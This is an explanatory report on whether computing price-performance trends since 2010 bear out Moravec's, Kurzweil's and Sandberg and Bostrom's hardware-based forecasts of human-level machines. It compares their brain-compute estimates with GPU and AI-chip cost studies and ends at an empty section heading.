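# Do hardware trends since 2010 support the forecasts of machine intelligence?

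## What did futurists expect hardware to show?

Forecasters who use hardware to predict machine intelligence estimate how much computing a human brain does and assume that the long fall in the cost of computation will continue. They take the year in which a brain's worth of hardware becomes affordable as the rough date of human-level machines. The two best known are Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who worked on the question from the early 1970s, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, who worked on it from the 1980s. By 2005, both expected such hardware to be affordable by about 2030 at the latest.

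The forecasters' argument has three premises: that a brain's work takes a certain amount of computation and memory, that falling prices will make this amount affordable by a certain year, and that the software needed to turn such hardware into an intelligent machine will arrive in time. The brain's requirements are a question for neuroscience, and estimates of them differ by many factors of ten. The price trend can be tested against records year by year. The forecasters had the least evidence about the software, since nobody had written it, and they argued mostly from history.

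### Units and rates of growth

Computers store information in bits, each either 0 or 1. Eight bits make a byte, a million bytes a megabyte, a thousand megabytes a gigabyte and a thousand gigabytes a terabyte. Moravec measured speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Most later work uses FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations per second on floating-point numbers. These are numbers with a movable decimal point, which scientific programs and neural networks use.

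Kurzweil wrote of "calculations per second", which Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, treats as roughly the same as FLOP/s. To convert MIPS to FLOP/s, she uses an empirical relation from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom: millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89. This makes 100 million MIPS about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. A one-for-one conversion would give three times as much, which hardly matters in estimates this rough.

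Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys, though the futurists usually quoted it per $1,000. Density is the number of transistors or bits on a given area of chip or disk. It affects price because a manufacturer who fits more bits on the same surface can usually sell each one for less. Energy per operation, in joules, determines the electricity bill and the heat a machine must shed. One watt is one joule per second, so a chip that does 10¹² FLOP/s at 100 watts does 10¹⁰ operations per joule.

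The word "memory" covers both working memory and storage. Working memory, today almost always a type of chip called DRAM, holds what the processor is using and loses its contents without power. Storage (disks, flash drives, tape) keeps its contents without power, costs much less per byte and responds much more slowly. A forecast about cheap memory can therefore come true for disks years before it comes true for DRAM.

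If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, its doubling time in years is

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

If the price of a gigabyte of memory falls 15% a year, a dollar buys 1/0.85 = 1.176 times as much memory as the year before. The annual growth rate g is then 17.6%, and the doubling time T is about 4.3 years. A tenfold gain takes 3.32 doublings, so the price falls to a tenth of its starting level in about 14 years. If memory per dollar doubled every year, this would take a little over three years.

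The most famous trend of this sort is Moore's law. According to Kurzweil (2001) in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel noted in the mid-1970s that engineers could fit twice as many transistors onto a chip every 24 months. Kurzweil added that the smaller circuits also ran twice as fast, because the electrons had less distance to travel. Moore's law describes the number of transistors, but the forecasts of machine intelligence depend on how much computing power a fixed sum buys. Moravec and Kurzweil both plotted this price-performance, on charts that start decades before the first transistor.

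### Moravec: from the retina to the brain

The retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does a job that robots also do. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used it as an exchange rate between nerve tissue and computing. About a million fibres leave the retina through the optic nerve, and each carries a signal about one small patch of the image, such as an edge or a movement. The retina seems to process about ten such images per second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in comparable video. Matching the retina therefore takes

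1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The human brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec put at 100,000 times that of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computation per cubic centimetre as the retina, the whole brain does the equivalent of 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec's estimate works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can emit 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His figure assumes efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Such programs existed for edge detection but not for most of what the brain does, so nobody could check whether the same number of instructions per neuron would be enough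 for the rest.

The factor of 100,000 is also uncertain. The dimensions Moravec gives for the retina (less than a centimetre square, half a millimetre thick) imply only that the brain is at least 30,000 times as large. Whether to scale by volume at all is a bigger uncertainty. Moravec preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. But by his own counts the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, so scaling by neuron number would reduce the total by a factor of 100, to 1 million MIPS.

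Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. Ordinary chess programs spend about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. He may have been right, but he had no separate measurement of that fraction. A tenth or a thousandth would have sounded about as plausible, and the match would have supported a very different estimate.

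Moravec based his estimate of the brain's memory on synapses, the junctions between neurons, which seem to hold most of what the brain remembers. He allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, which makes 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. The number of megabytes equals his estimate of the brain's speed in MIPS, and he saw the same ratio of about one megabyte per MIPS throughout the history of computing. Memory divided by speed is roughly the time a computer needs to run once through its memory, which is one second at this ratio. Buyers maintain the ratio by choosing whether to spend their next dollar on speed or memory. The first Macintosh of 1984, with half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, felt fast but could hold only small programs. The last model with the same processor speed had four megabytes and was intolerably slow.

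The rule makes the forecast harder to satisfy than the MIPS figure alone would. For a $1,000 machine to hold 100 terabytes, its memory can cost at most one cent per gigabyte, even if the processor is free. A cheap disk would be too slow, because the machine has to run through all 100 terabytes in about a second.

Moravec thought human-like machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000. He observed that the largest supercomputers of 1998 already did a few million MIPS and that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough for a human mind, but he did not expect anyone to tie up a $20 million machine on work that any person can do. Grace found the $1,000 threshold puzzling, because a brain at that price that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour and could earn several hundred times that. She expected someone to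 build such a machine by the time it cost $1 million at the latest, which would be a bit over a decade earlier on the price trend she used.

Moravec based his trend on the speed and price of about 150 machines built since 1900. In *Power and Presence* (1998), the summary of a chapter of his book *Robot*, he gives a doubling time of two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and one year by the late 1990s. He also gives a little over 100 MIPS for a personal computer in 1997. Reaching 100 million MIPS from there requires a millionfold increase, or twenty doublings. That would take until 2017 at one doubling per year, 2027 at one every 18 months, and 2037 at one every two years. Personal computers cost somewhat more than $1,000 at the time, which adds a year or two to each date. Moravec's own date was the 2020s, "before 2030" for a home computer. This allowed for some slowing,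 but not for a return to the pace of the 1970s.

Moravec knew that chip engineers were predicting the end of the trend, but he inferred from the industry's past success that it would overcome the next obstacles too. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip measured about three micrometres, experienced engineers had published long lists of reasons why miniaturisation would stop, among them heat, impurities and the wavelength of light. Research laboratories already had solutions, and progress sped up. In 1996 the same worries returned at 0.1 micrometres. Moravec expected existing techniques to last another decade, enough for chips with over 100,000 MIPS and memory chips with tens of billions of bits. After that he counted on components that exploit the wave nature of electrons. When he wrote, these worked mostly at a few degrees above absolute zero, but at about 0.01 micrometres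 they should work at room temperature.

Moravec also argued from history that software would keep up with hardware. Robot vision had improved as computers got faster. At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, at 10 MIPS a complex gray patch, and at 100 MIPS a road. But from 1960 to 1990 the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS, because spending per machine fell as fast as computing got cheaper, from $10 million in the mid-1960s to $10,000 in the late 1980s. Moravec blamed this for much of the field's slow progress. Available computing power grew again in the 1990s, and he took that decade's successes as evidence that software improves when hardware does. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought instead that existing computers were sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

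Moravec also expected manufacturers to train each program on a computer perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own and then copy the result. His $1,000 figure therefore covers the hardware to run a mind but not the cost of making the first one.

### How Moravec's forecast moved

Moravec describes his earlier figures in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In 1974 he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and arrived at about 10¹² operations per second. Intel had begun to make a computer on a single chip, and he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million such chips in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he saw that no such programme was coming, and he thought instead that a supercomputer-class machine could reach that power in about 20 years if people tried as hard as the weapons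 laboratories did.

In the mid-1980s, for his book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec again estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's. He scaled up by neuron count and got 10¹³ operations per second, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by about 2020 or 2030. For *Robot* in 1998, he scaled by volume instead and got 10¹⁴ operations per second, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach by about 2030.

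Between 1974 and 1998, Moravec's forecast date moved from the mid-1980s to about 2030. Most of the delay came early and was about money, as he stopped counting on government funding and then on supercomputers. From *Mind Children* to *Robot*, the target became a hundred times harder, because he now required ten times more computing at a tenth of the price. The date barely moved, because his data for the 1990s showed computing costs falling faster than before.

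By 2009, Moravec thought that acceleration had not lasted. In an article that year, which Grace quotes, he wrote that reductions in cost and size had "abated" since 1990, that a home computer now did about 10,000 MIPS, and that closing the gap would take "about 20 or 30 years". Closing a gap of a factor of 10,000 in that time means a doubling every 18 to 27 months. This moved his forecast to between 2029 and 2039, and he still expected robot intelligence to surpass human intelligence well before 2050.

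### Kurzweil: a curve that steepens

Kurzweil generalised the trend into a "law of accelerating returns". He argued that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies better tools for the next, so progress is exponential and the rate of progress itself rises. He plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. His points curved upward on a logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth would be a straight line. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2001.

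Moore's law played a modest part in this scheme. Kurzweil counted it as the fifth stage in computing hardware, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Each earlier technology improved slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, and the next one took over. He expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to continue the trend. Because he expected transistor shrinking to slow, only slower improvement in price-performance would count against his forecast.

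He also derived the acceleration from a small model. Let V be the speed that a fixed sum buys, and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, since engineers design new computers with the help of the old ones. V then grows in proportion to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time. Next Kurzweil let N, the world's spending on computers, grow exponentially as well, and made the growth of W proportional to N × V. Now the doubling time shrinks as spending rises, and V follows a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate also grows exponentially. (The essay's closing formula has an exponent that grows only with the square of time, but the equations that lead up to it do yield a double exponential.)

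The result holds only if each unit of knowledge adds as much speed as the one before, with no increase in difficulty, and spending rises exponentially forever. Kurzweil considered the first assumption conservative because innovations tend to multiply each other's effects.

The curve that he fitted to the twentieth-century machines is

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11,

where S is the number of calculations per second for $1,000. It makes a definite prediction for the 2010s. S should rise from about 1.1 × 10¹² in 2010 to about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ in 2020, a factor of a thousand in ten years, or one doubling per year.

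To get a date from the curve, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. This gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, two hundred times Moravec's figure. On the curve, $1,000 buys that much computing around 2023. Elsewhere in the same essay, he wrote that supercomputers would match a brain by 2010 and personal computers by around 2020. His projections from 2000 on assume the simple calculations of a neural network, which he took to be at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional ones. He estimated that this difference was equal to about six years of progress.

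His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) had been slightly bolder. It forecast that in 2019 a $1,000 computing device, in 1999 dollars, would roughly match the computational ability of a human brain, according to the MetaFilter forum thread *Reinvent Yourself* (2016), which reproduces the book's forecasts for that year.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gave the fullest statement and collected several estimates of how much computation the brain performs. Moravec's extrapolation from the retina gave 10¹⁴ calculations per second. A model of how people locate sounds needed 10¹¹ for a task that occupies at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which implies about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum scaled up to 10¹⁵. Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ to be conservative, and estimated that simulating each neuron in full detail would take 10¹⁹. The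 three estimates agree well, but all of them extrapolate from regions that researchers could already model, which are likely to be the easier ones to model.

His chart showed ordinary personal computers reaching 10¹⁶ by 2025. He moved the date when $1,000 would buy this capacity up to around 2020 because of two shortcuts. One was to use chips designed for a single kind of repetitive calculation, which he thought could improve price-performance a thousandfold. The other was to use the idle capacity of computers on the internet. He also mentioned a third shortcut, using transistors that work with continuous signals as neurons do, which might gain three or four orders of magnitude over digital circuits.

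Kurzweil made a separate forecast for memory. He assumed that an expert masters about 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge in a field, that this is 1% of what a person knows, and that a chunk takes about a million bits. The total is 10¹³ bits, or 1.25 terabytes. Based on an industry roadmap for RAM, he expected this much memory to cost $1,000 by around 2018, or 80 cents per gigabyte. Moravec allowed one byte per synapse, which gives a total 80 times larger. When Kurzweil counted every connection in detail, he got 10¹⁸ bits, 100,000 times the figure he used in his forecast.

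Differences of this size did not trouble him. He wrote that if his estimate of the brain's computation were too low by a factor of a thousand, the Singularity (his name for the point at which technological change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow) would come only about eight years later. A factor of a million would delay it by about fifteen years, and a factor of a billion by about twenty-one. These figures are correct for his curve, and such short delays are why hardware-based forecasts can seem so robust. But the delays depend entirely on the doubling time. If price-performance doubles every 4.3 years, as in the example of prices that fall by 15% a year, a factor of a thousand delays the forecast by 42 years.

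Kurzweil was more careful about software than his reputation suggests. "The hardware computational capacity is necessary but not sufficient," he wrote in the 2005 book, and he called the software of intelligence "even more critical". In Edge's interview *The Singularity*, he also called software the more controversial part. He expected it about a decade after the hardware. AI Impacts reconstructs his reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015): the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year, and working models of brain regions followed closely behind, so the understanding needed to copy the brain's methods would also grow exponentially.

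Ray Kurzweil expected, based on both hardware and software, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, a machine has to converse so well that judges take it for a person. He bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that this would happen by then.

Kurzweil's later dates depend on the same curve. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, or probably about 10²⁰ with specialised chips and shared computers. By the mid-2040s it would buy 10²⁶, his estimate for all human brains together. Spending a trillion dollars a year would then add a billion times humanity's capacity annually, so he dated the Singularity to 2045. Getting from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in a dozen years or so requires computing power per dollar to double about every five months. AI Impacts could not see why a billionfold surplus should mark the disruption when the events of the early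 2030s would not, and treated the figure as at best an upper bound.

### Sandberg and Bostrom: the same method with wider margins

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom, then at Oxford University, published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain and running a faithful copy of it on a computer. Like Moravec and Kurzweil, they estimated the brain's computation and extrapolated the price of computing. But they declined to choose a single estimate, because the computation an emulation needs depends on how much biological detail it has to include, and nobody knows how much that is.

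Grace reports their figures for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop considered most plausible. A network of spiking neurons, which tracks the pulses that pass between cells, requires 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A model of the electrical processes within each cell requires 10²², and one that also tracks the cell's chemistry requires 10²⁵. The lowest of the three is 10,000 times Moravec's figure, if an instruction counts as one FLOP. The figures are not quite comparable, because Moravec's is for a program that does what the brain does, while an emulation must also reproduce how the brain does it.

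Sandberg and Bostrom set a threshold of $1 million and gave two sets of dates, one from the price trend of ordinary retail computers and one from that of supercomputers. The earliest year for a spiking network was 2042 on the retail trend and 2019 on the supercomputer trend. For the electrical model the years were 2068 and 2033, and for the chemical model 2087 and 2044. The chemical model needs seven orders of magnitude more computing power than the spiking network, so the dates imply that computing power per dollar doubles about every 23 months on the retail trend and every 13 months on the supercomputer trend. At the lowest level of detail, the choice between these two reasonable trends moves the date by 23 years. Going from the spiking network to the electrical model, or from 10¹⁸ to 10²², moves it by 26 years on the retail trend. The uncertainty about prices was therefore nearly as large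 as the uncertainty about the brain, but people can check prices as the years go by.

### Targets with a date

Some futurists' forecasts cannot be tested. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie complained that most of Kurzweil's predictions had so many loopholes that they were almost unfalsifiable. His example was Kurzweil's 2005 claim that computers would "disappear" by 2010, which smartphones confirm or refute depending on how one interprets it. Kurzweil himself counted 89 of the 108 predictions in his 1999 book as "entirely correct" by the end of 2009.

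The hardware forecasts are easier to test, because most of them name a quantity, a price and a year. However, Kurzweil's "calculations" may be simpler than a FLOP in a conventional processor, and his date of around 2020 for 10¹⁶ calculations per second assumes specialised chips and shared computers. The memory in Moravec's $1,000 machine follows from his rule of one megabyte per MIPS; he did not price memory separately.

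| Author and year of forecast | Quantity | Price or machine | Target year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Over 100,000 MIPS on a processor chip; tens of billions of bits on a memory chip | Single chips | About 2008 |
| Moravec, 1998 | More than 100 million MIPS | Largest supercomputers | About 2008 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 million MIPS, with 100 million megabytes | $1,000 | 2020s |
| Moravec, 2009 | 100 million MIPS | Home computer | 2029 to 2039 |
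| Kurzweil, 1999 | Computing ability of one human brain | $1,000 in 1999 dollars | 2019 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second | Supercomputer | 2010 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second | $1,000 | About 2023 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹³ bits of working memory | $1,000 | About 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ calculations per second | $1,000 | About 2020; 2025 without the shortcuts |
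| Kurzweil, 2005 | A computer passes the Turing test | None given | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁷ calculations per second | $1,000 | Early 2030s |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10²⁶ calculations per second | $1,000 | Mid-2040s |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (spiking network) | $1 million | 2019 or 2042 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10²² FLOP/s (electrical model) | $1 million | 2033 or 2068 |
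| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10²⁵ FLOP/s (chemical model) | $1 million | 2044 or 2087 |

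## How fast has computing become cheaper since 2010?

The computing speed that a dollar buys on the chips AI developers use has doubled about every two to two and a half years since 2010. Moravec and Kurzweil had expected it to double roughly every year. Published estimates of the doubling time range from under two years to five, mostly because researchers count different chips, prices and kinds of arithmetic. For ordinary processors, which supplied most of the two men's data, doubling took longer than any of these estimates.

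If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, a dollar buys 2⁴ = 16 times as much computing after ten years. If it doubles every year, the pace Moravec saw in the late 1990s, a dollar buys 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much. That gain would take 25 years at the slower pace.

### Why ordinary processors slowed down

A processor works in steps, and its clock rate is the number of steps per second. For decades chip makers raised the clock rate with every generation, and in 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM explained why this did not overheat the chips. The heat from one transistor is roughly

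P = C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (the charge it takes to switch it, per volt), V the voltage and f the clock rate. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old length. Capacitance and voltage can then both fall to 0.7 of their old values, and the clock can run 1.43 times as fast. P falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49. The transistor's area also falls to 0.49, so a square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before.

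In the mid-2000s the voltage stopped falling, because transistors that work at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. At a fixed voltage, the same shrink leaves each transistor producing the same heat (0.7 × 1 × 1.43 = 1) in half the area, which doubles the heat per square millimetre. So chip makers kept desktop processors at around 3 or 4 billion steps per second, and clock rates have risen only slowly since.

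Single cores, the parts of a processor that each run one stream of instructions, improved more slowly as gains in clock speed slowed. In the sixth edition of their textbook *Computer Architecture*, John Hennessy and David Patterson put the gain in processor performance at 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% a year until 2011, at most 12% a year until 2015 and about 3.5% a year after that. At 3.5% a year, performance takes 20 years to double.

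Retail prices followed the same pattern. In *Trends in Computing*, Blok (2011) tracked Canadian advertisements for ordinary PC parts each month and updated the figures until January 2021. By then, processor speed per dollar was flat. His best fit was a doubling every 1,564 months, with an error margin more than three times as large. This slightly understates the improvement, because the fit gives most weight to the last 18 months and Blok assigned a single speed factor to all of Intel's Core i7 processors, which left out any gains between i7 generations.

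Transistors kept shrinking, and chip makers used the extra ones to put several cores on a chip. More cores help only when a program's work can be divided among them, which is mostly not the case for word processors. Neural networks benefit because they spend most of their time multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). Each entry in the result is a sum of products that does not depend on the other entries, so thousands of cores can calculate them at once.

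Graphics processing units, or GPUs, already had this design, because the pixels of an image are also largely independent of one another. Boards with Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, have up to 16,896 cores for 32-bit arithmetic, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) took new types of chip and cloud computing into account and found that the cost of computation had kept falling rapidly. In its data, the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s.

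### What the studies measured

The first estimates for GPUs suggested that prices were falling more slowly than before. Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, reported that computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years, but that this now seemed to take about twelve. The underlying investigation, AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, found that the lowest available price of 32-bit computing speed fell tenfold every 10 to 16 years, which means price-performance doubled every 3 to 4.8 years. Grace acknowledged that her sources conflicted everywhere and that current prices did not match what past trends predicted, perhaps because of bad conversions between measures. But she doubted that a difference in measures explained the slowdown.

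A larger study by the same group, AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), used 38,138 market prices for 352 GPU models between 2011 and early 2020. Its main author, Asya Bergal, removed the lowest 5% of prices, which were often one-off bargains, and tracked the lowest remaining price per FLOPS. For 32-bit calculations, this price fell at a rate of tenfold in about 17 years, so the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every 5.1 years. At manufacturers' release prices, the rate was tenfold in 12.5 years, or a doubling every 3.8 years. Later comparisons often give the study's result as 4.4 years, about midway between the two.

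In *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu looked at GPUs in general rather than only the cheapest. They merged two datasets into one of 470 models from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, released between 2006 and 2021. They found that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.24 to 2.72. Among the 26 models used for notable machine-learning systems, it doubled every 2.07 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu trusted the estimate for all 470 models more, because AI laboratories may have moved to better GPUs as their budgets grew. The interval for the 26 models, 1.5 to 3.1 years, is also wide enough to include both estimates.

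Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by Hobbhahn, Lennart Heim and Gökçe Aydos, covers 47 chips commonly used in machine learning since 2010. For the 33 with usable prices, 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years. Some of these chips, such as Google's TPUs, were available only for rent, so the researchers estimated their prices from rental rates, assuming a 40% profit margin.

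Del Sozzo and his co-authors, all at MIT, studied only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, 102 models from 2007 to 2025, because most AI developers use these. They left about a third out of the price analysis because those models had no published price. For the rest, speed per dollar rose 31% a year at 32 bits and 41% a year at 16 bits, doubling every 2.5 and 2.0 years respectively. They did not adjust for inflation, so the real gains were slightly higher.

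In August 2026, Epoch AI published the first estimate that weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. Across 24 AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, the average dollar bought 49% more performance each year (90% interval 36% to 66%), so performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years.

| Study | Chips and period | Measure | Doubling time | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | GPUs, about 2011–2017 | Cheapest 32-bit speed | 3.0–4.8 years | 4–10 times |
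| AI Impacts, 2020 | 352 GPUs, 2011–2020 | Cheapest 32-bit speed, market prices | 5.1 years | 4 times |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | GPUs, 2007–2020 | Cheapest 32-bit speed, release prices | 3.8 years | 6 times |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | GPUs, 2015–2020 | Cheapest 16-bit speed, market prices | 3.0 years | 10 times |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit speed, all models | 2.46 years | 17 times |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 machine-learning chips, 2010–2023 | 32-bit speed, release or rental prices | 2.1 years | 27 times |
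| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit speed, release prices | 2.5 years | 15 times |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit speed, release prices | 2.0 years | 31 times |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, 2023–2025 | Average dollar spent, speed × bits | 1.7 years | 54 times, if it lasted |

### Why the estimates differ

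Estimates differ partly because some track the best chips and others the typical ones. In Epoch AI's 2022 data, price-performance doubled every 2.95 years among the GPUs that had the best price-performance of their month, more slowly than in the whole sample. AI Impacts also tracked the lowest available price per unit of computing speed, which helps to explain its long doubling times.

The result also depends on whether one uses release prices or market prices. GPUs get cheaper after their release, so the best bargain in any year may be a model from several years before, which a series of release prices misses. Bergal thought market prices were closer to what people paid. Market prices rose in 2017, when cryptocurrency miners bought up GPUs, but this hardly affects her result, since the trend up to 2016 was almost the same (a tenfold fall in 16 years). The start date explains a little more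 of the difference, since release prices from 2011 on give 13.5 years instead of 12.5.

The estimate of 49% a year for 2023 to 2025 needs the most caution, because the period covers only about one product generation. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most buyers were still buying the H100 and a closely related model. It then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, came to dominate the market. Starting or ending the study a year earlier would have produced a quite different growth rate. The prices are also estimates, because large buyers negotiate in private.

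The biggest differences come from the number format. In Bergal's data, a tenfold fall in price took 17 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 10 years for 16-bit arithmetic and 4.5 years for the 16-bit multiply-and-add operations that Nvidia's newest chips did with special circuits. Bergal thought that much of the faster fall could be catching up, as manufacturers gave more of the chip to 16-bit work, rather than faster improvement in the underlying technology. Epoch AI tracks the special circuits separately from a chip's ordinary cores. Del Sozzo's group at MIT puts both in one series, because they compete for the same space on the chip, and uses whichever is faster. Its 16-bit series also uses 32-bit speeds for chips before 2016, which had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, so part of the 41% a year comes from the switch of format.

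For 32-bit arithmetic, a doubling of computing per dollar about every 2.5 years fits both large recent samples. That is slower than even Moravec's revised expectation of 2009, which required a doubling every 18 to 27 months. For AI developers who could use 16-bit arithmetic, computing per dollar doubled in about two years, which is within his revised range but about half as fast as he had hoped in 1998.

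### Fewer bits and specialised circuits

A number with more bits is more precise, but it takes more memory and a larger circuit to process. A 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits, and a 16-bit number about three. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values, and four bits can distinguish 16. Scientists who simulate the weather or a bridge need many digits because small errors build up. Neural networks usually work nearly as well with fewer digits because they sum over so many rough numbers.

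Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and "tensor cores" in 2017. An ordinary core multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third in one clock step. Each of the first tensor cores did 64 such operations in one step, enough to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of numbers and add a third table. According to Epoch AI, a machine-learning chip that does 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is on average about 8 times as fast as the same chip doing ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit whole numbers, it is about 13 times as fast on average, and the H100 is about 30 times as fast. A factor of 8 is three doublings, which would have taken seven years at the rate 32-bit speeds were rising.

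Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down a decade of such gains by source in his talk *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). His chart starts with the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, and ends with the H100 at 4,000 trillion, a thousandfold gain for a single chip that runs a trained network. He split the gain into four factors, which multiply to 1,000. He attributed a factor of about 16 to number formats and 12.5 to complex instructions, which tell the chip to do many multiplications at once. New manufacturing processes, from 28 to 5 nanometres, contributed 2.5. The remaining 2 came from sparsity, a way of skipping multiplications by zero. Developers have to prepare their networks for sparsity, because it works only if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero.

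Dally's breakdown seems right in outline, but his factor of 2.5 for manufacturing probably counts only how much better the same circuit works in a newer process. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, the number of transistors on machine-learning chips doubled every 2.9 years, an 11-fold increase over a decade, while the chips became only slightly larger. Designers needed those additional transistors to build the tensor cores, so smaller transistors contributed much more than a factor of 2.5. The line between formats and instructions is also somewhat arbitrary. On tensor cores, halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so going from 32 bits to 8 would give a factor of 4. Dally's factor of 16 is presumably higher because a multiplying circuit shrinks with roughly the square of the number of bits.

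His thousandfold gain is also per chip, not per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the price of each year's best Nvidia GPU rose 22.7% a year, or about 7.7-fold over a decade. Adjusting for that reduces the gain to roughly 130-fold per dollar, or about 32-fold without sparsity and with 16 bits instead of 8. The MIT group's measured gain of 41% a year at 16 bits comes to 31-fold over ten years, so the two estimates nearly match when measured on the same basis.

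A later version of Dally's slide, hosted by the National Academies, extends the chart to Nvidia's B200 and a gain of 5,000 times in 12 years. Most of the new factor of five came from four-bit numbers, which doubled the contribution of number formats, and from putting twice as much silicon in each chip. Buyers have to pay for the extra silicon, so it helps them less than the speed gain suggests. And after 4 bits, designers can halve the format only twice more, to a single bit. Del Sozzo and his co-authors therefore object to "Huang's law", a claim named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that GPU performance rises 25-fold in five years. A version Nvidia presented in 2024 compares 16-bit speed in 2016 with 4-bit speed in 2024. It implies growth of 138% a year, nearly double the fastest rate in Del Sozzo's data.

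Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 to 2025 multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's score. This removes most of the effect of shorter number formats, but probably not all of it. Nvidia's B300 is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, rather than the usual twice, so its 4-bit arithmetic still raises its score.

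Some of these gains reduced performance for other users. Scientific programs often need 64-bit numbers, but the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best GPU peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since, as the company used chip space for tensor cores instead. On GPUs with few 64-bit cores, 64-bit speed per dollar has grown only 4.9% a year, doubling every 14 years.

### Did transistors stop getting cheaper?

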